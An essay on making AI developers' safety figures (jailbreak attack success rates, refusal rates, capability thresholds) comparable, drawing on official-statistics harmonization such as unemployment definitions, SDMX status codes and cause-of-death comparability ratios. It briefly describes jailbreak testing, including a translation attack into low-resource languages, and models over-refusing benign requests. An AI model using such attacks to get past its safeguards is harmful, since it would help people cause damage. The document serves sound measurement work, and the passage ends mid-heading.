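# What official statistics harmonization teaches about making AI safety metrics comparable across developers

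## What makes two figures comparable

Companies that build large AI models publish safety figures for them, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, how often attackers get around those refusals, and how much the model could help someone make a weapon. Each company designs its own tests and counts the results its own way, so two figures with the same name can measure different things. National statistical offices face a similar problem when they compare income or poverty across countries. They address it through harmonization, which makes figures from different producers comparable enough for a stated use without requiring identical methods.

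### Two rates of 5 percent

Suppose two developers each report a jailbreak success rate of 5 percent. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. The success rate, usually called the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of harmful goals for which a grader judges that an attempt to make the model comply succeeded. A reader can conclude that the two models are equally resistant only if five things match: the requests, the number of attempts, the safeguards switched on, the grader and the version of the model.

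Testers can make a set of requests as easy or as hard as they like. For the fixed jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to score worse. Tests with almost the same name can also differ in difficulty. For its older model GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted StrongReject, a public jailbreak test, and removed the examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. A competitor that ran the full set would probably face an easier test.

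The number of attempts can change a rate enormously. A one-shot ASR gives each goal one attempt, while an any-of-k ASR counts a goal as met if any of k attempts succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that if attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request with a 1 percent chance per attempt therefore reaches about 60 percent over 90 attempts. Suppose the two developers both report 5 percent, but one uses a one-shot rate and the other an any-of-100 rate. If attempts are independent and all requests are equally hard, the second developer's 5 percent corresponds to about 0.05 percent per attempt, a hundredth of the first developer's rate. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true ratio would be different, but the two models would clearly not be equally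 resistant to attack. The testing company Gray Swan avoids the ambiguity by printing the number of attempts with the score. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon with a 5.7 percent "chance of a break within one attempt" on requests for help with chemical weapons.

Safeguards matter because customers rarely use a bare model. The company that runs a product usually adds a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message, and often classifiers that block some exchanges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much difference the system prompt alone can make. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, and without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of single-message harmful requests. On the consumer site claude.ai, the share was 99.53 percent. About 5.3 percent of responses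 therefore facilitated harm through the API, compared with about 0.5 percent on claude.ai. Anthropic ran both tests without the further protections it applies in production. Different product names can also refer to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products share one underlying model, which the company offers to the public as Fable, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and to approved organizations as Mythos.

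The grader is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a refusal, a success or a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues tried an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and scored it in several ways. The mean attack success rate was 96.0 percent with a keyword search, which counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7 percent with a language model that also checked how specific and convincing the response was.

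Comparable figures must also specify the version of the product they measure. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The product kept its name, so any refusal figure for its biology answers also needs a date. Versions can also differ within one company's reports. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and that readers should generally not compare scores from earlier system cards directly with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets have changed.

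### Refusals, capabilities and system cards

A refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model declines, and readers can't judge it without knowing what the requests were. A low rate is bad when the requests are harmful, because the model often helps people do damage, but good when they are harmless, because the model rarely turns away people with legitimate questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refuses 0.34 percent of benign requests about sensitive subjects on claude.ai. Both companies correctly present these as good results.

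Making a model refuse more harmful requests tends to make it refuse more harmless ones too. A model that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful requests but be useless. Fable 5.1 refused a small share of benign requests with the claude.ai system prompt and none without it. For this reason, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Toward a safer future* (2026), introduced an index that gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The firm built it from four existing public tests and one of its own, which checks whether models keep refusing under attack. Readers still need the separate rates to see whether a model errs by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones.

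Subtracting a refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 sometimes gives an attack success rate (ASR), but a model can refuse and still help. Anthropic found this when Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then gave procedural detail about injecting more safely. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged many responses of this kind. The two rates may also count different units. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test yields a share of attacks, while an ASR, despite its name, is usually a share of goals, and several attacks may serve one goal.

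A dangerous-capability evaluation instead tests whether a model can do, or assist with, something that could cause severe harm, even if the model would normally refuse. Developers often compare the results with a threshold. For example, Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological risk covers a model that could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, which covers a model that could functionally replace rare expert talent.

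These results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and other means that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A poor score may reflect weak elicitation more than the model's ability. Refusals can also lower the score, so Anthropic tests the less restricted Mythos configuration to measure underlying capability and Fable to see what ordinary users get.

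Most of these figures reach the public in a system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, where a developer reports a model's safety testing. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how AI systems are built, tested and used. They are long, with more than 200 pages for Fable 5.1, and already contain comparisons between companies. Anthropic says it generally takes its figures for other developers' models from those developers' published results or from public leaderboards, and ran the tests itself only in some cases.

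### Comparable quantities, valid measurements

The bare statement "5 percent" doesn't specify what statisticians call an estimand, the exact quantity that a figure is meant to estimate, including its population, conditions and counting rule. In a jailbreak test, the population is the kind of harmful goal that matters, and the test requests are only a sample of it. The conditions include the attempts made and the safeguards in place.

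Two testers who choose different counting rules can measure different things. When Claude Fable 5 declined a task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. Artificial Analysis included these fallback answers in its scores, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026). Another testing firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Neither firm made a mistake, because a customer who wants to know what the product delivers and a researcher who wants to know what Fable 5 itself can do need different estimands.

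*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to ASRs and explains it with a clinical trial. After three years, 65 percent of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40 percent of those on the standard treatment. The researchers use these percentages to estimate the two survival rates in a wider population. If they had measured survival at two years in one group and at three years in the other, everyone would dismiss the comparison, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues show that published jailbreak studies make a similar mistake when they compare one-shot rates with any-of-k rates.

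From this they derive two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each figure must be a valid measurement of its own estimand. The 5 percent example can fail either condition. If one developer allowed a single attempt and the other a hundred, the estimands differ, and even perfect grading would not make the figures comparable. If both meant to measure one-shot success on the same kind of goal, but one used a keyword search that mistook gibberish for dangerous advice, the estimands match but that developer's figure is wrong.

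A figure that meets both conditions may still not be worth having. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Every developer could apply that rule accurately, and the resulting rates would be valid and comparable, but they would measure something unrelated to safety. Someone has to argue separately that the estimand captures what people care about, and on a contested subject such as hate speech that argument may never be settled.

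Two figures can also differ because of sampling error. Any test uses a limited number of requests, and a different draw would have given a slightly different result. A rate of 5 percent from 200 independent requests has a conventional 95 percent margin of about 3 percentage points either way. With 20,000 requests, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points. A larger sample does not correct a biased grader or a mismatch in the number of attempts, so it can make a flawed comparison look more precise. Anthropic, for example, gives margins of 0.73 and 0.08 points for Fable 5.1's harmless response rates on the API and on claude.ai. The two rates differ by almost 5 points, far more than sampling error could explain, even though both come from the same model.

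### The same problem in official statistics

A national statistical office collects and publishes a country's official figures on matters such as population, work, prices and living conditions. It seldom controls every source. Some figures come from its own surveys and others from administrative records that another body set up for its own purposes, but users want to compare the results across regions, years and countries. *GSS harmonisation support*, the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British government analysts, warns against comparing surveys that use different questions or definitions, statistics that use different samples (such as the whole United Kingdom and Wales only), and administrative sources that differ in collection method and quality. The jailbreak example has a counterpart to each of these problems.

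A survey can have the same estimand in every country and still measure it wrongly. *Harmonising socio-demographic information in household surveys of official statistics* (2005), by Körner and Meyer of Germany's Federal Statistical Office, describes how a European Union survey defines a household. Members live together and share expenses, and further rules cover cases such as a person who is temporarily in hospital. Körner and Meyer doubted that people filling in a paper form would absorb all of this, and thought that some would answer from their everyday idea of a household.

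Statisticians have two broad ways of dealing with such differences. Input harmonization requires every producer to use the same questions, tests and procedures. The European Community Household Panel, a survey of incomes and living conditions that began in the 1990s, started out this way, with uniform questionnaires and detailed common rules. Output harmonization requires every producer to deliver a figure that meets a shared definition, by any method. The panel's successor, EU-SILC, follows this approach. European regulations fix the results that countries must deliver, but national offices have considerable freedom in how they obtain them. For instance, the Nordic countries take income data from registers, while Germany set up a new survey.

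Input harmonization can force an office to abandon methods that fit its other national statistics, while output harmonization can let differences in method affect the results. Granda and Blasczyk (2016) observe in *Data Harmonization* that projects almost never use one strategy alone. The British guidance treats harmonization as a spectrum that includes merely telling users what they cannot compare.

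For AI developers, input harmonization would mean running the same requests with the same number of attempts and the same grader. Output harmonization would mean that each developer reports, for example, a one-shot attack success rate for a stated kind of harm with stated safeguards on, but decides how to measure it. Whether either would work depends on three questions. The first is whether safety metrics can share definitions when companies disagree about what counts as harm. The second is whether developers can standardize their documentation so that each figure comes with its metadata, the structured information on definition, coverage, method and known breaks that a reader needs to interpret it. The third is whether anyone can convert existing scores using a concordance table, which maps the scores of one test to those of another, or whether developers would have to test their models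 again.

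## How statistical offices define, document and classify what they count

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reported in *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026) that Germany's unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in October 2026, with 1.781 million people unemployed. Its table lists Germany between Denmark, at 6.6 percent, and Estonia, at 8.2 percent. Readers can compare these rates because statisticians agreed in advance, though not as completely as the table suggests, on who counts as unemployed, how to label the figures and what to record about their origin.

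### Who counts as unemployed

The definition of unemployment comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, and the International Conference of Labour Statisticians (ICLS), which it convenes. Under the ILO's *Resolution to amend the 19th ICLS resolution concerning statistics of work* (2023), working-age people are unemployed if they had no employment during a short reference period, normally one week, did something to look for work during the last four weeks or month, and were available to start. One hour of work for pay or profit in the reference week makes a person employed. Employment takes priority over unemployment, and unemployment over being outside the labor force, so everyone of working age falls into exactly one group. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is the employed plus the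 unemployed.

European statisticians would count a woman as unemployed if she did no paid work in a given week, had applied for a job two weeks earlier, and could start one ten days after the week ended. If she had given a one-hour paid piano lesson that week, they would count her as employed. If she could not start for a month because she had to arrange childcare, they would count her as outside the labor force and exclude her from the unemployment rate.

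The ILO lets countries test availability in the reference week alone or add up to two weeks after it, and a country that used only the reference week would put the same woman outside the labor force. Countries also choose the lowest working age, taking into account their school-leaving and employment laws. People who have already found a job need not search, and each country decides how soon the job must start, generally within three months.

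The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2240* (2019) settles these choices for the EU's labor force survey, a large household survey that every member country runs. To count as unemployed, people must be aged 15 to 74 and able to start work within two weeks after the reference week, and those who have already found a job must be due to start within three months. The ILO advises against an upper age limit, so a 76-year-old looking for work would count as unemployed in a country that followed its advice, but not in the European rate. Two rates can therefore both follow the ILO's three tests and still have slightly different estimands.

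If the woman in Leipzig takes part in the survey, an interviewer normally questions her within five weeks of the reference week. In 2022, the German statistical office processed an average monthly sample of 41,000, according to the European Commission's *Sources and Methods for MUR*, a collection of national notes on the monthly unemployment rate. The office weights the answers to match the population and adds them up. A statistical program then smooths the monthly results into the trend that Eurostat publishes.

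### How the number travels

Statistical offices send such figures to one another in SDMX, a standard for exchanging statistical data and metadata. Each figure is identified by a set of dimensions, such as country, month, sex, age group, unit and seasonal adjustment. Each dimension takes its value from a code list, a fixed list of permitted values. For the German figure, the unit is PC_ACT, Eurostat's code for a percentage of the active population, which is another name for the labor force. If a user changes the age code from everyone to people under 25, the database returns a different rate. Organizations that exchange data also share the structure. The European Central Bank republishes the unemployment series, and its *Labour Force Survey Indicators* refers users to a data structure that Eurostat maintains.

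SDMX also has attributes, which qualify a figure without identifying it. Another ECB dataset has attributes for an observation status, a confidentiality status, a comment and a "pre-break value". The observation status codes come from SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025). Code B marks a break in series, where the content or method differs from that of the preceding figure. D marks a slight departure from the usual method, E an estimate, P a provisional value that the producer considers almost certain to be revised, and U low reliability. A receiving organization that fills a gap itself marks the value I, for imputed.

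Where status codes are optional and a figure has none, users can assume the code A, which marks a normal value. An unchecked figure therefore looks the same as one that was checked and found normal. The SDMX list gained codes for a status that is unknown, or that an outside organization did not supply, only in November 2025. AI developers who adopted a similar system would need such codes from the start, since a blank next to a refusal rate could mean "nothing unusual" or "nobody recorded it".

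A record can also be complete but misleading. The European Commission collection notes that the headline German series is a trend, which is smoother than ordinary seasonally adjusted data, but that the online database labels it "SA", for seasonally adjusted. A program that reads that label cannot detect the difference.

When definitions differ too much for a flag, producers can split the series. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), which covers the Sustainable Development Goals, lists separate unemployment series for the 13th ICLS standard, from 1982, and the 19th, from 2013. The later standard restricts employment to work for pay or profit, so it does not count a farmer as employed for growing food mainly for her own household, as the earlier one could. The indicator therefore has two series codes, which let users distinguish a country's switch between standards from a change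 in its labor market. One-shot and any-of-k attack success rates would need separate codes for the same reason.

### A metadata report with its fields filled in

Codes leave little room for explanation, so European statisticians also write reference metadata, a structured description of each dataset. The usual template is the Euro SDMX Metadata Structure (ESMS). A broader template, the Single Integrated Metadata Structure (SIMS), combines the ESMS headings with those of the EU's quality reports. Both have headings for comparability between places, comparability over time, coherence with other statistics on the subject and coherence within the dataset.

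Eurostat's *Unemployment by sex and age* (2026) is the ESMS report for the monthly unemployment data. The record below combines its entries with the October release and the German notes.

| Field | Entry for Germany, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Value | 4.1 percent; 1.781 million people |
| Population | Usual residents aged 15 to 74, outside collective or institutional households |
| Definition | No work in the reference week, active search in the past four weeks, ready to start within two weeks |
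| Source | Monthly results of the labor force survey; the headline figure is a trend |
| Observation status | No flag in the release; P (provisional) would fit, because the German office expects to update its source data |
| Sampling error | Not available on a monthly basis |
| Comparability, geographical | An entry about France's overseas departments; none about Germany |
| Comparability, over time | Eurostat adjusts for possible breaks in the survey series |
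| Coherence, cross-domain | Not comparable with counts of people registered as unemployed |
| Coherence, internal | Monthly data before seasonal adjustment agree with published survey results |
| Revisions | Up by 0.2 points in March 2026; figures back to 2009 revised in June 2025 after the census |

The cross-domain entry probably prevents the most mistakes. Many countries also publish the number of people registered as unemployed, and Eurostat explains that registration rules differ between countries and do not follow the ILO definition. The entry on revisions helps readers judge small changes. Germany's rate rose by 0.3 points in the year to October 2026, only slightly more than the revision in March.

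Other entries are thin. A template provides a place for each fact, but the author still decides how much to write there. Under geographical comparability, Eurostat mentions only the French overseas departments, although the table mixes trends, seasonally adjusted survey results and estimates that draw on registers. It describes those differences further down, under data compilation. The missing sampling error matters too. Denmark's published rate fell from 6.6 percent in July 2026 to 5.7 percent in August, then rose to 6.7 percent in September. That looks more like noise than a brief boom, but readers can't check because the report gives no margin of error.

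### Classifications and the tables that link them

The labor force survey also records the industry in which people work, using a classification, a set of categories that covers every case without overlap. The European Commission requires codes compatible with NACE, the EU's classification of economic activities. The United Nations maintains a worldwide counterpart, ISIC, and the United States, Canada and Mexico share a third, NAICS. Concordance tables link such systems.

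Computer services illustrate two kinds of link between ISIC and NACE. In the versions current when the Commission wrote its 2019 rules, ISIC class 6201 and NACE class 62.01 both covered computer programming. This link was one-to-one, so a statistician could copy the figure from one classification to the other. ISIC class 6202 covered both computer consultancy and the management of computer facilities, which NACE divided into 62.02 and 62.03, so the link from ISIC to NACE was one-to-many.

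Converting figures from a finer classification to a coarser one is easier than the reverse. Suppose country A uses ISIC and reports 10,000 workers in class 6202, which combines computer consultancy and facilities management. Country B uses NACE, which separates the two, and reports 7,000 workers in consultancy and 1,000 in facilities management. B's statisticians can add their two classes to get 8,000, which is exactly comparable with A's 10,000. To compare consultancy alone, A's statisticians must split their figure, but the concordance table lists the two NACE classes without giving the share of workers that belongs in each.

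They can estimate the shares from businesses coded under both systems. Suppose a sample of 400 such businesses has 2,000 workers, with 1,500 in consultancy and 500 in facilities management. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, which divide the 10,000 workers into 7,500 and 2,500. Counts of businesses need different weights because the facilities management firms are larger. If 360 of the 400 businesses are consultancies, those weights are 0.90 and 0.10. Weights can also become outdated. If the true division of workers later moves to 60–40, the old weights put 7,500 people in consultancy when there are 6,000, which is 25% too many.

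A many-to-many link needs weights for several categories at once. When the EU replaced an earlier version of NACE, it divided "other software consultancy and supply" between programming and computer consultancy, and the new consultancy class also took in the old class for hardware consultancy. In general, each new total is a weighted sum of the old ones:

new total for class j = Σᵢ (share of old class i that belongs in j) × (old total for class i)

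The shares for each old class add up to 100 percent. Suppose the old software class had 8,000 workers, of whom 70 percent belong in programming and the rest in the new consultancy class. Suppose also that the old hardware consultancy class had 1,000 workers, all of whom belong in the new consultancy class. Programming then gets 5,600 workers and consultancy gets 2,400 + 1,000 = 3,400. Converting back requires different weights, since about 71 percent of the new consultancy workers came from the software class. Both conversions give estimates of class totals, which can't be used to classify a particular firm.

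If an office has no data coded both ways, it can at least report the problem. In SDMX, code K marks a category whose data the producer has included in another category, and code W marks the category that contains them. Country A could publish all 10,000 workers under consultancy, marked W, and leave facilities management empty, marked K.

AI developers who sort harmful requests into different categories must do similar arithmetic to compare results, but they publish rates rather than totals. A developer with separate success rates for chemical and biological requests can't add them to match a competitor's combined rate. It must weight each rate by its number of requests, and the results may still not be comparable because the competitor may have used a different mix of requests.

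### Same questions or same results

The EU's labor force survey is less standardized than the European Community Household Panel, which used uniform questionnaires, but more standardized than EU-SILC, which lets countries choose their methods. The European Commission prescribes flowcharts for the questions on employment and unemployment. These fix the concepts and their order, but not the number, translation or wording of the questions. Countries must get the answers that decide a person's status from interviews rather than registers, with narrow exceptions. They should ask about work "for pay or profit", but where this is hard to translate they may use two questions or, as a last resort, leave out "profit". Countries may stop asking about job search methods once a person reports using one, or ask about all nine. Either way the person counts as searching, so the choice doesn't affect the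 unemployment rate, but it would make a table of search methods not comparable across countries.

Response rates vary even when the survey questions are the same. The response rate in Czechia was about 69 to 70 percent in April 2022, and Denmark's was between 40 and 50 percent that year, according to the European Commission collection. In Hungary it fell from 77.8 percent for the first reference week of one May to 52.3 percent for the last. Statisticians weight the results by sex, age and region to compensate. If unemployed people are less likely to respond than employed people of the same sex, age and region, this weighting doesn't correct the resulting error, which may differ from country to country.

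The monthly unemployment rate is closer to pure output harmonization, because the EU defines the result and countries produce it in three ways. Germany, Denmark and others calculate it from each month's interviews. Belgium, Spain, France and others send Eurostat their counts of registered unemployed people, which Eurostat adjusts to agree with quarterly survey results. A third group, which includes Ireland and Malta, makes a similar adjustment itself and sends Eurostat the estimate.

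Each route affects the figures differently. Small monthly samples, such as the Danish office's 10,000 to 12,500 people, can make a series jump. Registers produce steadier figures, but administrative changes can affect them. In January 2025 the French employment service changed its method, and Eurostat had to model the change in youth unemployment from December to January to keep the series comparable. Countries that use registers also revise their recent months when new survey results arrive. In March 2026 such an update lowered Slovenia's rate by one percentage point. The rates in Eurostat's table therefore have the same definition but differ in noise and risk of revision, so a ranking of countries half a point apart is not very reliable.

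A rule for AI tests modeled on the labor force survey would define what counts as an attempt and as a success and set the order of the steps, while letting developers keep their own software. It would probably remove the largest mismatches. It would not remove differences that arise while people carry out the procedure, such as those in response rates.

### "Harmonisation, not standardisation"

Statistics producers in the United Kingdom answer to different governments. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run many of their own public services, and each has its own statisticians. The Government Analysis Function describes its policy as "Harmonisation, not standardisation" because data collection, laws and users' needs differ between the nations. It offers producers common definitions, survey questions and suggested presentations, some of which they can adapt. The national code of practice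 recommends the standards unless a producer has a good reason not to use them.

On some subjects there is no common question to recommend. The Government Analysis Function's *Harmonised standards and guidance* lists full standards for general health and unpaid care, but only guidance for mental health, gender identity and the definition of a household.

*The adequacy of UK-wide comparable statistics and data* (2025), by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees the UK's official statistics, distinguishes coherence from comparability. Statistics are coherent if producers have documented and explained the differences between related ones, and comparable to the degree that users can compare them. For the Government Analysis Function, comparability involves awareness of differences, and coherence is about how well statistics combine. OSR warns that such overlapping definitions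 can confuse users and take projects in different directions.

OSR proposes a scale of six tiers, adapted from work by the Fraser of Allander Institute, a Scottish economic research group.

| Tier | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full comparability | One UK-wide collection and analysis | Personal well-being |
| Direct comparability | Separate collection, closely aligned definitions and methods | Court case timelines |
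| Meaningful comparability | Methods differ, but the figures are good enough for a stated use | Homeless households in temporary accommodation |
| Conceptual comparability and coherence | Similar concepts and explained differences, but no valid comparison | Fuel poverty |
| Conceptual comparability, not yet coherent | Similar concepts, differences not fully explained | Local government finance |
| Not comparable, with a data gap | At least one nation has no figure | Regional prices |

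OSR considers most homelessness statistics not comparable between nations. Each nation has its own homelessness policy, and its officials record cases according to that policy, so a difference between the totals may reflect who qualifies for help rather than how many people lack a home. However, government statisticians established that the number of homeless households in temporary accommodation can support meaningful comparisons. They had to examine that measure and its uses, since no general rule about homelessness data would have singled it out.

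Comparison was easier where producers planned for it. The *Findings and recommendations* chapter of OSR's review describes the Homes for Ukraine settlement scheme, for which all four nations paused at the start of data collection to agree on comparable data. None of them had an established series to protect. AI developers also have few long series, but each already has tests, graders and categories that suit its own policies.

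### Known differences of unknown size

The documentation for the UK's fuel poverty statistics meets most of the requirements of a metadata standard. Each UK nation uses its own sources and methods, and users can read how these differ, but they still can't compare the nations or calculate a UK figure. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) found that government statisticians had concentrated on such explanations, and that understanding differences better does not by itself make statistics more comparable.

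Status codes have the same limit. Users who see a B next to a figure know not to take the change from the previous period at face value, but they can't tell how much of the change is real. When new EU rules for the labor force survey took effect in January 2021, the European Commission therefore also required each country to send Eurostat either correction factors for its main employment and unemployment series or the recalculated series, from 2009 to 2020. Fully break-free totals for the EU first appeared in February 2022, according to Eurostat's *LFS main indicators*. To produce such corrections, statisticians have to estimate what the earlier figures would have been under the new rules, for instance with a bridge study that measures the same cases both ways. Similarly, if a developer flagged a change of grader and its attack success rate fell from 5 to 3 percent at the same time, readers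 would know that the new grader might explain some of the fall, but not how much of it came from the model.

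## Official figures counted or measured in two ways

Statisticians have several ways to measure how much a new definition or method changes a figure. If they have detailed records, they can recalculate the figure, and if a classification has changed, they can code the same records again. The effect of a new questionnaire is harder to measure, because answers depend on who asks and how. In the early 1990s, American statisticians tested a new questionnaire in a large trial and confidently forecast its effect, but most of the forecast effect did not appear.

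### Canada's unemployment rate on American definitions

In 2026, during a trade dispute, US President Donald Trump claimed that Canada's unemployment rate was 10 percent and climbing rapidly. *Explaining Canada’s superior employment rate* (Simpson, 2026) pointed out that the official rate for July was 6.4 percent, compared with 4.1 percent in the United States. Simpson added that Canada's method produces a rate about one point higher than the American method would, so the fair comparison was between 5.4 and 4.1 percent. Trump was still talking about Canadian unemployment in late September, when *Trump Insists Canada Has 'Big Unemployment.' Here's What the Data Says* (Ventura, 2026) compared his claims with the data.

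The one-point correction rests on work by Statistics Canada, whose *Measuring Employment and Unemployment in Canada and the United States* lists the differences between the two countries' household surveys. Canada counts people as unemployed if their only job search was looking at job advertisements, if they had not searched but had a job starting within four weeks, or if family responsibilities, personal matters or a vacation kept them from being available for work. The United States puts these people outside the labor force. However, it counts full-time students looking for full-time work as unemployed, which Canada does not.

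Canada and the United States both depart slightly from the ILO's standard for measuring unemployment. Canada accepts reading job advertisements as a job search, and the United States doesn't count people who are waiting to start a job as unemployed. Recalculating the Canadian rate on American definitions therefore makes it comparable with the American rate but no closer to the ILO's standard.

The Canadian survey records enough about each person for statisticians to recalculate the unemployment rate on American definitions. Taking out the people who only read job advertisements lowers the rate most, and adding the students raises it a little. Together, these and smaller changes lowered the rate by an average of about one percentage point between 2007 and 2013. Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, February 2026* (2026) gives an official rate of 6.7 percent and a rate of 5.6 percent on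 American definitions, compared with 4.4 percent in the United States. The adjustment narrowed the gap between the countries from 2.3 points to 1.2, so definitions explained a little under half of it.

The correction was much larger early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In the table, the official Canadian rates for 2020 come from Statistics Canada's *The Labour Force Survey now has 50 years of monthly comparable trends*, and the other 2020 rates come from its *Unemployment rate up in both Canada and the United States in August*.

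| Month | Canada, official (%) | Canada, US definitions (%) | United States (%) | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| May 2020 | 14.2 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| February 2026 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

In May 2020 Canada's official unemployment rate was one point above the American rate, but on American definitions it was one and a half points below. Subtracting the usual one point from Canada's official rate would have given 13.2 percent, the same as the US rate, and wrongly suggested that the two countries were level. The correction depends on how many people are in the groups that the two countries treat differently, and the pandemic presumably changed that number. Revisions may also explain part of the larger correction, because the official figures come from a later publication than the recalculated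 ones, and Statistics Canada revises its seasonally adjusted data every year.

In normal times, subtracting one percentage point from Canada's official unemployment rate is probably good enough for a quick comparison with the American rate. Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026) put the Canadian rate at 6.4 percent, which would be roughly 5.4 percent on American definitions. But no recalculation can remove differences in how the surveys reach people. Canadians must by law answer their survey, while Americans can decline theirs. The Canadian sample covers about one household in 240, compared with one in 2,000 in the United States.

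AI developers could make similar recalculations if they kept instance-level data, which means each test item, response and grade behind an aggregate score. A developer that made 100 attempts at every harmful goal and stored all the grades could calculate a one-shot attack success rate to compare with a competitor's. Calculating an any-of-100 rate from only one attempt at each goal would require an assumption about how attempts relate to each other. Canadian statisticians would have the same problem if their interviewers recorded only whether people had searched for work, and not how.

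### Infant deaths without the earliest births

The infant mortality rate is the number of children who die before their first birthday for every 1,000 live births. Countries differ in how they record babies born extremely early, many of whom die within hours. If American officials register such a baby as a live birth and then a death, while officials elsewhere record a stillbirth or nothing, the American rate will be higher even if the same share of babies survive.

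MacDorman, Mathews and colleagues (2014), in *International Comparisons of Infant Mortality and Related Factors*, dealt with this by leaving out births before 24 weeks of pregnancy. This lowered the 2010 US infant mortality rate from 6.1 to 4.2 deaths per 1,000 births. With all births included, the US rate was 3.8 higher than Finland's rate of 2.3. After the exclusion, the US rate was still about twice the rates in Finland, Sweden and Denmark, a gap of roughly 2.

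This adjustment is cruder than the Canadian one because it discarded every birth that countries might record differently, whereas Canada's statisticians moved people between groups and kept everyone in the calculation. Many of the deaths it removed were real and correctly registered. If more American babies are born extremely early, excluding them removes part of a real American disadvantage along with the differences in registration. The adjusted rates are comparable, but they cover only babies born at 24 weeks or later.

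### Death certificates coded twice

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's system for coding diseases and causes of death. The United States coded deaths under the ninth revision, ICD-9, from 1979 to 1998 and has coded them under ICD-10 since 1999. ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in ICD-9, and different rules for choosing one underlying cause when a doctor lists several conditions. The recorded number of deaths from a given cause could therefore rise or fall in 1999 without any change in what people were dying of.

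To measure this, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new revision ÷ deaths assigned to it under the old revision

The researchers first had to match the categories, much as a concordance table does. For instance, the old list of causes combined accidents with the adverse effects of medical treatment, and the new list separated them. If the researchers had divided the new accident total by the old combined one, the ratio would have reflected both the change in the list and the change in coding. To avoid this, they worked out which ICD-9 codes corresponded to each cause on the new list.

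The sample had 17,791 deaths from septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10. The ratio is 1.1949, an increase of almost 20 percent. One change that raised the count was that ICD-10 moved septic shock from ill-defined symptoms to septicemia.

States could use these national ratios to convert their own figures. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* multiplies the state's 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 by 1.1949 to get 379, the number Wisconsin would have expected under ICD-10. In 1999 the state recorded 376. The published figure therefore rose 19 percent in a single year, nearly all of it because of the new coding.

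| Cause of death in Wisconsin | Ratio | 1998, ICD-9 | 1998, converted | 1999, ICD-10 | Apparent change | Change after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septicemia | 1.19 | 317 | 379 | 376 | +19% | −1% |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | 1,909 | 1,333 | 1,423 | −25% | +7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | 513 | 797 | 1,169 | +128% | +47% |
| Heart disease | 0.99 | 13,673 | 13,479 | 13,802 | +1% | +2% |

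The conversion reverses the direction of the change for influenza and pneumonia. Deaths from Alzheimer's disease seemed to more than double, and even after conversion they rose by almost half. The table can't show how much of that rise was real. Doctors may have become more willing to write "Alzheimer's" on certificates, or the national ratio may not have suited Wisconsin.

The Wisconsin Department of Health Services also gives a range of 375.3 to 382.7 for the converted septicemia figure, and treats the 1999 count of 376 deaths as unchanged because it falls within that range. The range covers only the uncertainty in the national ratio, which is small because the ratio is based on about 20,000 deaths. Deaths in a single state also vary by chance from year to year. For a count of about 376, the usual 95 percent margin for that variation is about 38 deaths either way, so a real change of 5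 or even 10 percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Why pneumonia fell by 30 percent

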